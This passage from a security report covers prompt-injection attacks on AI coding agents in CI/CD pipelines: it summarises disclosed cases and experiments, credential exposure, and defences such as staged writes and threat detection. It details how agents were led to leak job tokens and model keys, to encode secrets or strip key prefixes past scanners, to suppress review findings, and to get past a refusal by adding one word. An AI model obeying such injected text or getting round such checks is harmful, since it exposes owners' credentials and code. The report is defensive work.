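Isbarov and colleagues had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks for each route, then ran every version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 attacks through configuration files succeeded, and all 20 through descriptions failed. The gap between the two routes is therefore less likely to be luck, and it did not depend on one exact wording, at least for this model in the one workflow tested.

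The researchers also tried two Claude Code attacks, one that stole a token and one that suppressed a finding, on GitLab and Hugging Face, using workflows they wrote themselves. Both attacks succeeded through `CLAUDE.md` in all five runs on each platform. Through the pull request description, both always failed on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face the theft succeeded in all five runs and the suppression in one. Their Hugging Face workflow may not separate the pull request's text from the owner's instructions, though they didn't test that explanation. The experiment shows that configuration-file injection doesn't depend on GitHub, but it didn't test GitLab's own agent product.

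Much of the earlier research on prompt injection used simulated tools, which proved a poor guide to what happens on a runner. Researchers ran 69 combinations of attack, model and task through three simulators. Of those combinations, 14 had worked on live infrastructure.

| Simulator | Real attacks it classed as safe | Blocked attacks it classed as successful | Overall agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
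| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live runs more often than AgentDojo only because both predicted that every attack would fail, and most did. On a real runner, the step that fetches the code saves the job token in a file in the working directory. They missed the successful attacks because a simulated shell has no such file, so a model that obeys the attacker finds no token there. These simulators were not designed for CI/CD, and adding the runner's files and settings would bring their results closer to those of the live runs.

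Live testing also ruled out one suspected attack by outsiders. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed planting instructions in the error message of a failing test. An agent that repairs failed builds would read the message and move a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the job never started when the attack came from an outsider's fork. The workflow checks the triggering event for the pull request's details, and GitHub omits them from this type of event when a fork is involved.

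### What researchers found in deployed agents

Plain text in an issue remains a threat, though the table of models might suggest that it is fading. Researchers announced successful attacks on deployed agents at least four times between December 2025 and August 2026, and most of the attacks with published details used this kind of text. GitInject mostly replayed fixed payloads across many models, whereas someone attacking a single product can adjust the wording until it works.

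PromptPwnd (December 2025) describes an attack on an agent that Google used to triage issues in its Gemini CLI repository. The workflow placed each issue's title and body in the agent's prompt. Testing on a private copy with dummy credentials, Daelman hid instructions in an issue under a label that made them look like an addition to `GEMINI.md`. The agent copied its model key and job token into the body of the issue, and it could also access a Google Cloud access token. Google fixed the workflow within four days of his report. The workflow had passed the issue's text through environment variables, a standard defence that stops a shell from running the text as a command but doesn't change what the model reads.

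Claude Code Action and Codex Action normally run only for people with write access to the repository, but a setting in each opens them to everyone. Daelman found that with this setting on, an attacker could almost always get a privileged token out of Claude's action. An attack on Codex's action also required a second unsafe setting. However, GitInject found that in Anthropic's example triage workflow, which has this setting on, all three Claude models refused both attacks that came through issues. Different payloads and model versions may explain the conflicting results. Aikido claims that at least five Fortune 500 companies had vulnerable workflows, but it hasn't named the companies, and it sells a scanner that detects such workflows.

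**Comment and Control, April 2026.** Security researcher Aonan Guan took over three vendors' agents, working with Johns Hopkins University researchers on part of the project. The attack sent stolen credentials back to the attacker through GitHub. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account.

- Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review put the pull request's title straight into the prompt and gave the agent every tool and environment variable. The agent posted its model key and the job token as a security finding. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked the command that lists running processes and expanded its security documentation. It also said the action was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".
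- Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its model key in a public comment, after an attack that Techzine describes as using a fake instruction section. Google responded with extra warnings in the system prompt, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, and left the agent's tools as they were.
- GitHub's Copilot agent had three further defences: it removed secrets from the shell's environment, scanned commits for credentials and restricted network access. Guan hid instructions in an issue, and a maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot. The agent read four credentials from other processes that still held them, encoded them so that the scanner didn't recognise them, and committed them to a pull request, since the firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and called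 the exposure an architectural limitation that it was exploring ways to restrict.

Not every repository that used these agents was open to attack. ThreatCluster notes that an attack through a fork's pull request works only if the project has chosen to give its secrets to jobs triggered by forks. Guan warned that blocking a single command wouldn't be enough, because an agent can read the same process information in other ways.

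**The Claude Code action, June 2026.** Microsoft (2026) found that injected text could make Anthropic's general-purpose action leak its model key. The action could run shell commands in a sandbox with the secrets removed, but its file-reading tool ran inside the harness's process. Injected text presented as a compliance review got the agent to read the harness's environment, which contained the model key and could contain other credentials. The agent then printed the key without its opening characters. Those characters identify it as an Anthropic key, and without them neither the model's caution about secrets nor GitHub's scanner stopped the leak.

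Microsoft ran this test in its own lab, with the action open to people without write access. It reported the flaw on 29 April. On 5 May, Anthropic released version 2.1.128, which stops the file-reading tool from opening a set of sensitive system files.

The project began because Microsoft had seen injection attempts in public repositories. One targeted an automated bot in a fork of a large documentation project. An issue that asked for "diagnostic telemetry" led the bot to add a hidden image tag to a page. If someone had merged the change, the tag would have stolen visitors' session tokens. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test which payloads worked. The attacker didn't need to steal a credential, because the bot already had tools for reading files and opening pull requests.

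In August 2026, the security company Novee presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat conference. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the flaws were in the vendors' own repositories running default configurations, and that one issue from an untrusted user was enough to exploit them. According to SC Media, hidden instructions in an issue could make Claude Code run the attacker's code on the runner, potentially exposing tokens and allowing changes to the repository. The researchers then found a second flaw that let data out in requests to a Hugging Face repository. The Gemini CLI flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. These press reports carry less technical detail than the earlier disclosures, but the findings suggest that a careful team can't rely on default settings.

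### What each control costs

Most of the vendors' documented fixes closed one path but left the outsider's text and the agent's broad access in place. Isbarov and colleagues tested controls that a team can apply in its own workflow, running each one against five ordinary review tasks and the nine attacks that arrive through a pull request.

| Control | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still work | Which attacks remain |
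|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All |
| Don't save the job token on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four on judgement, theft of the Gemini key, denial of wallet |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four on judgement, denial of wallet |
| Remove Markdown files from the fetched code | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Two through the description, denial of wallet |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None tested |
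| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All, though the agent can't merge by itself |
| First three controls together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One on judgement, through the description; denial of wallet |
| First three plus trusted authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None tested |

The first control is one line in the workflow, `persist-credentials: false`, which stops the fetch step from saving the job token. It had no downside in these tests, and the researchers recommend it for every project that uses GitHub's fetch action, with or without an agent.

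Restricting tools prevented one ordinary task that needed a shell. The restriction also has to be tight. IBM's assistant allowed only listed commands, but Eykholt and colleagues found that two of them, ordinary utilities for finding and editing files, could start other programs. Guan recommends granting only the tools a job needs, since a list of forbidden tools will always be incomplete.

Restricting an agent's tools doesn't stop attacks on its judgement, because those attacks don't need any tools. An agent can only steal a token by reading a file and putting the contents somewhere, and a workflow can block either action. But it can approve the flawed token comparison just by leaving a warning out of its review, and the workflow can't block it from writing reviews because that is its job. The run looks normal in the log, and nobody can tell that a warning is missing without reviewing the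 code again.

In the date library's pipeline, the merge script turns that approval into a change on the default branch. If the agent could only advise, a maintainer would have to decide, but she would be reading the same misleading review, so the table still counts all nine attacks as successful under this control.

Removing Markdown files blocks the configuration files used in the test, but it also removes legitimate changes to documentation. It may not stop a later version of the attack that uses other file types. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML configuration files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript, though the test didn't cover either as a route for injection. A broader rule would keep every agent configuration file from an untrusted branch out of the job, but vendors decide which files count, and the list grows with new releases.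 This rule would also miss malicious files already merged or written by a compromised dependency during installation.

Running the agent only for trusted authors scored best because every attack in the test came from an outsider. This restriction blocks the attacks by denying outsiders the service, which defeats the purpose of an agent that reviews outside contributions. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run has a similar drawback, and after approval the agent reads the same text with the same permissions.

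For the date library, the most practical choice is to use the first three controls together. An outsider could still inflate the owner's bills or write a description that persuades the agent to approve a bad change. A cap on the length of descriptions would limit the bills. To catch bad changes, a person would need to review outside changes before the merge script accepts them, even when the agent has approved them.

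Microsoft suggests a simpler test: no workflow should combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The review agent has all three. It needs to read strangers' pull requests and post comments to do its job, so the team has to look for ways to remove its access to secrets.

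## Where credentials are held and how to keep them from agents

A team has to know every place where a job holds credentials before it can keep them from an agent. *Under the hood*, GitHub's account of how it designed Agentic Workflows, describes an ordinary job as a single trust domain in which every process can see the same environment variables and configuration files. This is convenient for fixed scripts, whose authors decide in advance what each step reads, but an agent with a shell may search for credentials because it is following instructions in text written by a stranger.

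### What code in a job can reach

A running job can have credentials in five places:

- Environment variables: workflows usually pass secrets to programs this way. Under `pull_request_target`, a job also gets a job token when its workflow file mentions no secret at all, as *on the software supply chain doom spiral* (2026) warns.
- Files: cloud tools, package managers and SSH keep keys in the home directory. GitHub's fetch step also saves the job token on disk by default, which several of the GitInject attacks relied on.
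- Process memory: GitHub's runner program holds the job's secrets while the job runs. In May 2026 attackers took over a popular action called issues-helper and read credentials from that program's memory, according to The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026).
- The cloud metadata service: a virtual machine in a cloud account can ask a local address for the credentials of its own role. This mainly concerns runners that a project hosts itself.
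- The identity-token address: if the workflow file allows identity tokens, GitHub gives the job an address that issues them, and any process in the job can use it.

*GitHub Actions 15 security pitfalls*, on blog.stephane-robert.info, recommends attaching a secret to the one step that needs it instead of to the whole job. This keeps the secret out of other steps' environments, but a program that reads the runner's memory can still find it. GitHub also hides secrets in a job's log, but only where the text exactly matches the stored value. Attackers in the Gheist campaign got around this by encoding secrets in base32 before printing them, according to Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026).

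In the example pipeline, the release agent's task is to choose a version number and write release notes. But it runs in the job that publishes the package, so it can also request the identity token that the registry accepts. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls such inherited access "ambient authority". Nobody decided that the agent should have it, and a list of the agent's tools wouldn't show it.

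### What a thief gets from each kind of credential

| Credential | Lifetime | Scope | Effect of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored secret | Until someone revokes it, unless it has an expiry date | Whatever the outside service lets the key do | The thief can use it from any machine, possibly for months |
| Job token | Until the job ends | One repository, with the permissions set in the workflow file | The thief can change that repository while the job runs |
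| Identity token | Minutes | Any cloud role or registry account that trusts the job | The thief can exchange it for credentials that outlast it |

The coding agent's app token falls between the first two rows. It expires after an hour, but a job that creates its own app tokens needs the app's private key, which is a stored secret. If the agent's job holds that key, anyone who steals it can keep making new tokens until somebody notices.

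Identity tokens replace the password that would otherwise sit in the project's settings for years, but they can still be stolen. Attackers stole one from the JavaScript project TanStack during a release, and 15 minutes of cloud access is plenty for an attacker with automated tools, according to blog.stephane-robert.info. The benefit is that a thief has to act quickly and steal another token for each new session, unless the first session has enough permissions to create a permanent way in.

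### The identity-token exchange

The owner of the cloud account has to set up the exchange once. Datadog Security Labs' *Exploring GitHub to AWS keyless authentication flaws* describes the two steps this takes on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The owner first registers GitHub as an identity provider, giving the address where GitHub publishes its signing keys, and then names that provider in the role's trust policy, which determines who may use the role.

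When the date library's deployment job needs access, it goes through these steps:

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token and states who will receive it, in this case AWS.
2. GitHub writes the token and signs it. The token names the repository, the branch, the workflow and, if the job uses one, the environment. An environment is a named deployment target, such as `production`, to which the project can attach its own rules and secrets.
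3. The job sends the token to AWS and asks for the production role.
4. AWS checks the signature and the intended recipient, then compares the token's details with the trust policy.
5. If they match, AWS returns temporary credentials for the role.

Trusted publishing works in the same way, except that the package registry does the checking and returns permission to upload a release.

The job can't forge any of these details, because GitHub fills them in. But the token identifies only the job, so AWS can't distinguish a request made by the deployment script from one made by an agent following injected instructions or by a malicious library that the job installed. The trust policy therefore has to exclude every job that might run such an agent or library.

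### One repository or one environment

A trust policy usually checks the token's subject, a short string that starts with the repository's name. Suppose the date library belongs to an organisation called `dates`. A policy that accepts `repo:dates/library:*` lets any workflow in the repository use the production role. Teams write such broad policies because these keep working when somebody renames a branch or adds a workflow. A stricter policy accepts only `repo:dates/library:environment:production`.

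When a job uses an environment, the environment's name replaces the branch in the token's subject. The stricter policy therefore doesn't check the branch, and the team has to restrict the environment in GitHub. The team can allow only the default branch to use `production` and require a named person to approve each deployment. Without such rules, a workflow on any branch can name the environment and get a matching token.

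| Who asks for the production role | Any workflow in the repository | Protected environment only |
|---|---|---|
| A workflow planted on a new branch | Gets it | GitHub blocks the job |
| The triage agent's job, if its workflow allows identity tokens | Gets it | AWS refuses |
| A deployment job altered by a merged change | Gets it | Gets it once the environment's rules are met |
| A malicious library inside the real deployment job | Gets it | Gets it once the environment's rules are met |

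The first row is a realistic threat in the example pipeline because the coding agent can push branches. GitHub requires a separate permission for changing workflow files. If the app token has it, a hijacked agent can write a workflow that requests the production role. Without that permission, the agent can still edit a build script that an existing workflow runs on every branch. If that workflow allows identity tokens, the broad policy lets the edited script obtain the production role too.

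The security company Wiz began tracking the Gheist campaign in September 2026 and found more than 13,500 branches that the attackers had planted from over 850 compromised accounts. Each branch carried a workflow that printed the repository's secrets. Pushing the branch could also start the project's own workflows, and Help Net Security reports that in some organisations these ran on the attackers' branches and obtained AWS roles. A policy limiting those roles to the default branch would have prevented this. One variant of the attackers' tool also targeted secrets attached to environments, which are often production credentials.

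Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Wiz found that the hold had stopped every public Gheist run it examined, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*. The hold doesn't apply to private repositories or self-hosted GitHub servers, and Wiz saw the workflows complete there.

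### Gaining privileges by starting a workflow

An agent can misuse a strong credential without holding it if it can start a workflow that holds it. Goel calls this privilege amplification. In his example, an agent in a locked-down container reads a pull request, follows malicious comments in the code, and triggers a workflow that deploys to production. The container works as intended, but the harmful commands run outside it.

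What the agent gains depends on how much of the workflow it controls. If it can only restart a fixed deployment of an approved version, it can waste money or undo a rollback. If it can also choose the branch, set a parameter that a script uses, or edit the script itself, it effectively has the workflow's credentials. An agent that can read the workflow's logs may also find tokens there.

To illustrate the problem, Goel gave an agent running on GPT-5.1 five tools, including a shell and a command that runs a pipeline. He ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences, then ten times with a simple defence, and counted the runs in which the agent went beyond its task.

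| Scenario | Unsafe runs without defences | Defence tested |
|---|---|---|
| Using a shell when file access would do | 40% | Allow only listed tools |
| Following instructions planted in a repository file | 90% | Filter the content |
| Reading secrets from the environment | 100% | Remove secrets from the environment |
| Running a pipeline script that sends secrets out | 100% | Check the script against a policy |

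The defences substantially reduced unsafe behaviour. However, Goel built the scenarios to show these risks, and ten unsafe runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The experiment shows that an agent can trigger a harmful pipeline without stealing anything itself, but not how often this would happen in a real project.

GitHub has some limits on these chains, such as requiring approval when a workflow opens a pull request with the job token. The coding agent's app token avoids that requirement, so the rest of the chain runs without human approval. A job token that can manage workflows is another exception, because it can start any workflow that accepts manual runs. The ability to start a workflow with chosen inputs is therefore an edge on the influence graph to that workflow and all its credentials.

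The team can restrict the edge by having the deployment workflow look up the latest approved release itself instead of accepting a branch or version from the caller. An agent could then choose when to deploy but not which release.

### The wfx-loot campaign

On 10 November 2026 an attacker began using stolen GitHub credentials to do to many repositories what a hijacked coding agent could do to the date library. Aikido, the company behind PromptPwnd, named the campaign wfx-loot. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* reports Aikido's count of 4,837 compromised accounts, which opened pull requests in 61,764 repositories. These pull requests only tested whether each token could write to the repository. The accounts didn't own 10,431 of the repositories but had access to them as collaborators or members of an organisation.

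Where a token worked, the attacker inserted a shell script of about 1,500 lines into an existing workflow, a new workflow on a temporary branch, or a command that runs when npm installs the project. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that at least 1,835 repositories, about 3% of those probed, ran the script and lost credentials. Counts rose as the attack continued, and Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* reports about 66,500 probes and 1,970 confirmed runs. These figures leave out private repositories, which outsiders can't see. The confirmed runs also show that GitHub's hold on suspicious runs doesn't stop every attack in public repositories.

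The script searched nearly every place listed at the start of this section, including process memory and the metadata service of self-hosted runners. It also exchanged GitHub identity tokens for sessions on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, as TecnoAndroid's *GitHub, 4.837 account violati per rubare segreti e chiavi cloud* describes. Where those sessions had enough permissions, the script used them to keep the attacker's access:

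- It created long-lived AWS access keys.
- It rewrote an AWS role's trust policy so that any AWS account could use the role.
- It added federated credentials to Azure applications, so that workflows in the compromised repository could sign in to Azure.

The usual response to a leak is rotation, which means replacing every secret that the thief may have copied. Rotation doesn't remove the second and third changes, because neither depends on a secret, so the attacker could still use the altered role or sign in to Azure from a workflow. A team also has to inspect the trust settings of every cloud account that the affected workflows could reach. It may not know to do this, because the attacker reverted the inserted code and deleted the run and its logs within about a minute.

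For the date library, the most effective precaution is to deny the production role permission to create keys or change trust policies, which a deployment job has no reason to do. An attacker who stole a 15-minute session would then lose access when it expired.

The script also forged passing status checks to get past branch protection. The example pipeline's merge script acts on the test result, so it should accept results only from the test workflow, rather than from any token that can post one.

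No AI agent took part in wfx-loot, and the attacker needed stolen tokens to start. The security company StepSecurity traced some of the tokens to the GitHub app of Fly.io, a hosting company. An attacker who hijacks a coding agent with permission to push branches doesn't need to steal tokens first.

### Agentic Workflows: an agent without secrets

GitHub's design for Agentic Workflows assumes that the agent will misbehave, so the agent should hold nothing worth stealing and have no direct way to change anything. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the design's parts, most of which run as separate containers on the same runner.

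The agent runs in its own container, so it can't read the memory of processes outside it. A second container, the API proxy, holds the model provider's key. The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which adds the key and passes them on. A third container, the gateway, does the same for the agent's tools. It holds their credentials and starts a separate container for each tool server. In the attack on GitHub's Copilot agent described earlier, the shell had no secrets, but other processes within the agent's reach still held them. The proxy and gateway prevent this by keeping credentials in containers whose memory the agent can't read.

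The agent's container has no direct internet access either. A firewall sends its web traffic through another proxy, which allows only the domains on a list. The workflow's author can add whole groups of domains, such as those needed to install Python packages.

A coding agent also needs compilers and other programs from the runner, but copying them into the container would be slow and require access to more domains. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the runner's files and covers selected directories with empty ones. This keeps the usual tools working, but the protection depends on covering every directory that holds a credential.

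The agent makes changes through staged writes, which GitHub calls safe outputs. A staged write goes through four steps:

1. The agent calls a tool, for example to open a pull request. The tool checks the form of the request and records it in a file, and nothing changes on GitHub.
2. When the agent has finished, the workflow saves the file as an artifact.
3. A threat-detection job examines the artifact and either passes it or stops the workflow.
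4. Another job, which has the necessary write permission, checks the request against the author's limits, cleans the text and carries out the change.

The central rule of GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) is that the agent's job must have no write permissions, though the agent can have a read-only token. The workflow author chooses which kinds of change to allow and how many, such as three pull requests per run. By default, an agent can comment only on the issue or pull request that started it, so injected text can't make it post elsewhere.

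The detection job is also an agent. GitHub's *Threat Detection* says that by default it uses the same AI engine as the main workflow, with a prompt that tells it to look for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code. If the job crashes or times out, the workflow stops without making changes. Workflow authors can add ordinary scanners, use them instead of the model, or switch detection off.

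### What each layer leaves open

| Layer | What it stops | What it costs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent container | Reading other processes' memory and most credential files | Some agents break without full access to the machine | Anything left visible by mistake; the read-only token |
| Proxies that hold keys | Copying the model key or a tool's credentials | More trusted software to maintain | Use of the model and the tools through the proxies |
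| Firewall | Sending data to domains not on the list | Someone has to maintain the list, and builds fail if it omits a domain | Data sent through permitted sites |
| Staged writes | Direct changes, and changes of the wrong kind or number | The agent can't act on the result of a change during the same run | Harmful content in a permitted change |
| Threat detection | Leaks and malicious code that the detector recognises | Another model run, false alarms, and timeouts on large changes | Whatever the detector misses |

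The model proxy protects the key but doesn't prevent an attacker from running up the owner's bill. GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't authenticate individual programs inside the agent's container, so malicious code there can make model calls that the owner pays for. The denial-of-wallet attack from GitInject doesn't even need malicious code in the container, because the agent itself makes the expensive calls.

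wfx-loot and Gheist show both the value and the limits of restricting the network. wfx-loot sent its loot to two servers belonging to the attacker, which a list of permitted domains would have blocked. Gheist used no outside server at all. Its workflows printed secrets into GitHub's own logs, and the attackers downloaded the logs through GitHub's normal interface. Neither campaign ran inside an agent's container, so the firewall in Agentic Workflows wouldn't have applied. In March 2026 GitHub published plans for a firewall and more narrowly scoped secrets in its general automation service, Techzine reports.

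Threat detection relies on a model's judgement, so it doesn't remove an edge. If the detector uses the same model as the agent, it is also weaker than an independent check, because wording that misleads the agent may also mislead the detector. A team can use a different engine for detection, but this adds another supplier and another key. Fixed scanners are more predictable but can only find patterns already described, such as the format of a known token.

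The specification acknowledges that staged writes can't stop an agent from producing content that looks legitimate and stays within every limit but is wrong for the situation. Approving a bad pull request is one example. GitHub suggests monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review.

### GitLost, a reported bypass

In July 2026 the security company Noma published an attack that needed none of the credentials GitHub had locked away. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, could reply with a comment, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

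Levi opened an issue in a public repository, worded as a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub's safeguards were supposed to prevent this, but after trying several variations, Levi found that adding the word "Additionally" led the model to rephrase its output instead of refusing.

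The attack leaked private files through a single comment that the agent was permitted to post, without escaping the container, stealing a key or contacting an outside server. The mistake was to give one agent strangers' text, private files and the ability to reply publicly. A workflow's ordinary job token covers only its own repository, so somebody has to grant access to others deliberately. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma demonstrated the leak on a workflow with this configuration, so not every user of Agentic Workflows was exposed.

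GitHub said in *Under the hood* that it planned controls based on whether a repository is public and who wrote the content. The October 2026 specification mentions a guard policy with settings for repositories, blocked users and a minimum trust level. An agent that can read only its own public repository has nothing private to leak, whatever its model outputs.

There is less evidence about the containers themselves. GitHub's *Daily Security Review* (2026), an automated April review of the firewall's code, recorded no escapes in its tests. But the project was testing its own product, and the design relies on the runner's operating system, the container software and GitHub's privileged containers having no exploitable flaws.

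### The example pipeline with staged writes

If the date library's team rebuilt all five agents on this design, each agent would get a container and a read-only token, and separate jobs would hold the other credentials. The built-in staged writes cover labels, comments and pull requests. Publishing a package and deploying to AWS require custom jobs, and the team would have to protect those jobs itself.

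By the earlier formula, the rebuild doesn't reduce an anonymous issue author's effective privilege at all. The jobs that carry out staged writes read what the agents produce, so they join R(s) and bring their credentials with them. P(s) still includes everything up to the production cloud role. The formula counts a credential whether an attacker can copy it or can only influence how somebody else uses it, and the rebuild changes which of these applies:

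| Credential | With a hijacked agent before | With a hijacked agent after |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | Copy it | Make calls through the proxy |
| Triage job's write access to issues | Copy the token and edit any issue | Add permitted labels and comments |
| Coding agent's app token | Copy it and push any branch | Propose a limited number of pull requests, with any code in them |
| Review job's write access | Copy the token, or approve a bad change | Approve a bad change |
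| Registry identity token | Request it and publish any package | Propose a version number and release notes |
| Production cloud role | Request it and run any command the role allows | Propose promotion or rollback |

The last row applies to the website visitor who plants text in the server logs. In the rebuilt pipeline, the deployment agent can still misread the logs and promote a faulty version, but it can't run commands in the cloud account. A fixed limit on error rates in the deployment job would prevent the worst promotions.

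To make P(s) smaller, the team also has to cut edges. After the cuts described earlier, to the coding agent's inputs and the shared cache, an issue's author can reach only the triage agent and the jobs that handle its output. P(s) then consists of the read-only token, write access to issues and the model key. The triage agent can access only the token, which is of little use to an attacker because the repository is public.

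Someone who submits a pull request can still get code into production, because pull requests change the code that the project releases. Even if a maintainer has to approve outside changes, she may miss malicious code, which then runs when the release job builds the package. If that job can also request the registry's identity token, the malicious code can request one too, even though the release agent no longer can. The team should therefore build the package in one job and publish it from another that runs no code from the repository.

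## When one agent relies on another

Publishing from a separate job protects the registry's identity token, but it doesn't change what the release agent reads. The agent bases the version number and release notes on other agents' descriptions, which may just repeat a stranger's claims.

An agent that acts on such a description can become a confused deputy, using its authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy described the problem in 1988. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe a confused deputy as a program that holds several kinds of authority and can't tell which one applies to the request in front of it. They give three reasons why agents make the problem harder. A model decides what the agent does, which makes it less predictable than a fixed program. The agent's authority comes from several people and services. The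 attacker's request arrives inside ordinary content, such as an email, instead of as a direct call to the program.

### How a stranger's request becomes a colleague's

Many projects install a library's patch releases automatically, because a patch release should contain only small fixes. An attacker who wants a harmful change to spread quickly would therefore like the release agent to publish it as an urgent patch. In the example pipeline, that could take five steps:

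1. A stranger opens an issue asking the date library to accept malformed dates. The issue says that the maintainers have already classed this as an urgent security fix.
2. The triage agent turns the issue into a task and describes it as urgent and approved.
3. The coding agent makes the change and repeats that description in its pull request.
4. The review agent finds that the code does what the description says and approves it. The merge script merges it.
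5. The release agent reads the description and publishes a patch release, with notes urging everyone to upgrade.

The messages between the agents were genuine, and each agent used its own credentials for a permitted task. None of them followed a hidden command. But in step 2 the triage agent restated the stranger's claim without saying who made it, so by step 5 the claim reads like another agent's statement of fact.

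Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case involving an office assistant. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user gave permission only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

### Sender, authority and origin

Before acting on the description, the release agent (or a check placed in front of it) may need the answers to three questions.

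| Question | Answer in the example | What could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the message? | The coding agent | A signature, or the app token that opened the pull request |
| Whose authority does it carry? | No maintainer's, because nobody approved an urgent release | A record of who delegated what, starting from a maintainer |
| Where did its content come from? | The issue's author | A label that stays with the text as agents rewrite it |

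Authentication covers only the first question. A check of the sender would pass, because the coding agent did open the pull request. For the other questions, Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one graph of who passed authority to whom and another of where content came from and where it can go. The influence graph used for the date library is of the second kind.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which checking only the sender failed to stop unsafe actions. A researcher agent passed material to a validator, which approved or refused each task, and an executor then acted on a database of email records. The team replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything and held the key for signing approvals. Without any checks, every unsafe action went through. Requiring a valid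 signature made no difference, because the compromised validator could sign. A separate check of each action against a written policy stopped all the unsafe actions.

That comparison was a single pass over 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. The researchers derived the policy from the same labels they used for scoring, so it already contained the right answers. A policy they wrote by hand, without the labels, worked just as well in further tests. Signatures can still stop an attacker who doesn't have the key from forging an approval or reusing an old one, although the experiment didn't test this.

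A hijacked review agent is in the same position as that validator. It posts its approval with a genuine job token, and a merge script that checks only where the approval came from will accept it.

### RELAY-1: a false claim of approval

RELAY-1, an experiment from July 2026, tested whether claiming prior approval could get malicious code through a pipeline much like the date library's. *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (Sidot, 2026) describes the setup, which connected five agents running on five models from three suppliers. GPT-4o mini triaged issues, Mistral Small wrote the code, Claude Haiku 4.5 scanned it for security problems, GPT-4o reviewed it, and Mistral Large approved and deployed it.

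The attack was a single issue asking for a feature to collect usage statistics. The requested code would send all of the program's environment variables, including its secrets, to an outside address. Sidot wrote a plain version of the issue and another saying that security staff had already approved the feature, so it needed no further review. The secrets were fake and the deployment was simulated. A run counted as a compromise if the deployed code would have sent out a planted secret.

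The experiment consisted of 280 runs. It also varied whether the scanner was present and whether each checking agent's prompt described that agent as the only security control or one of several.

| Version of the issue | Scanner | What the checking agents were told | Compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Present | Both versions, combined | 2 of 40 |
| Claims approval | Present | Both versions, combined | 4 of 40 |
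| Claims approval | Removed | "You are the only control" | 7 of 20 |
| Claims approval | Removed | "You are one of several" | 11 of 20 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. If the claim of approval had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about two times in three. Sidot later extended the plain version to 120 runs, and 8 of them (7%) ended in a compromise.

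Removing the scanner had a much clearer effect, raising compromises from 4 of 40 to 18 of 40. The worst result, 11 of 20, has a 95% interval of about 34% to 74%. But Sidot reports no runs of the plain issue without the scanner, so these figures don't show how much the claim of approval contributed.

The scanner reduced compromises even though it passed about 80% of the disguised changes when the issue included a claim of approval. When it flagged a change, the coding agent could remove the secrets from the code. The scanner also passed about 65% of changes from the plain issue, so the claim explains at most part of its failures. A detector that looked for dangerous code patterns flagged none of 40 changes because the code's syntax was ordinary.

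The agents' own notes are better evidence that the claim mattered. One reviewer mentioned the environment variables and approved the change, writing that they were "pre-approved under SEC-2291", the reference number in the issue. The triage agent never revealed its system prompt in 40 attempts, but keeping the agents' instructions secret gave no protection because the attack didn't depend on knowing them.

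Sidot also expected agents to check less carefully when told that others would check too. The scanner blocked 41% of plain changes when told it was the only control and 30% when told it was one of several, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Asking the scanner to explain what it had checked raised its blocking rate from 20% to 44% when it was told it was the only control, but made no difference when it was told it was one of several.

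RELAY-1 tested one scenario with one assignment of models to roles, and all five models are well behind current ones. Sidot published it through Senthex, which makes the firewall that recorded the runs. The paper recommends, but didn't test, a control that tracks where a request came from and acts when the request enters the pipeline.

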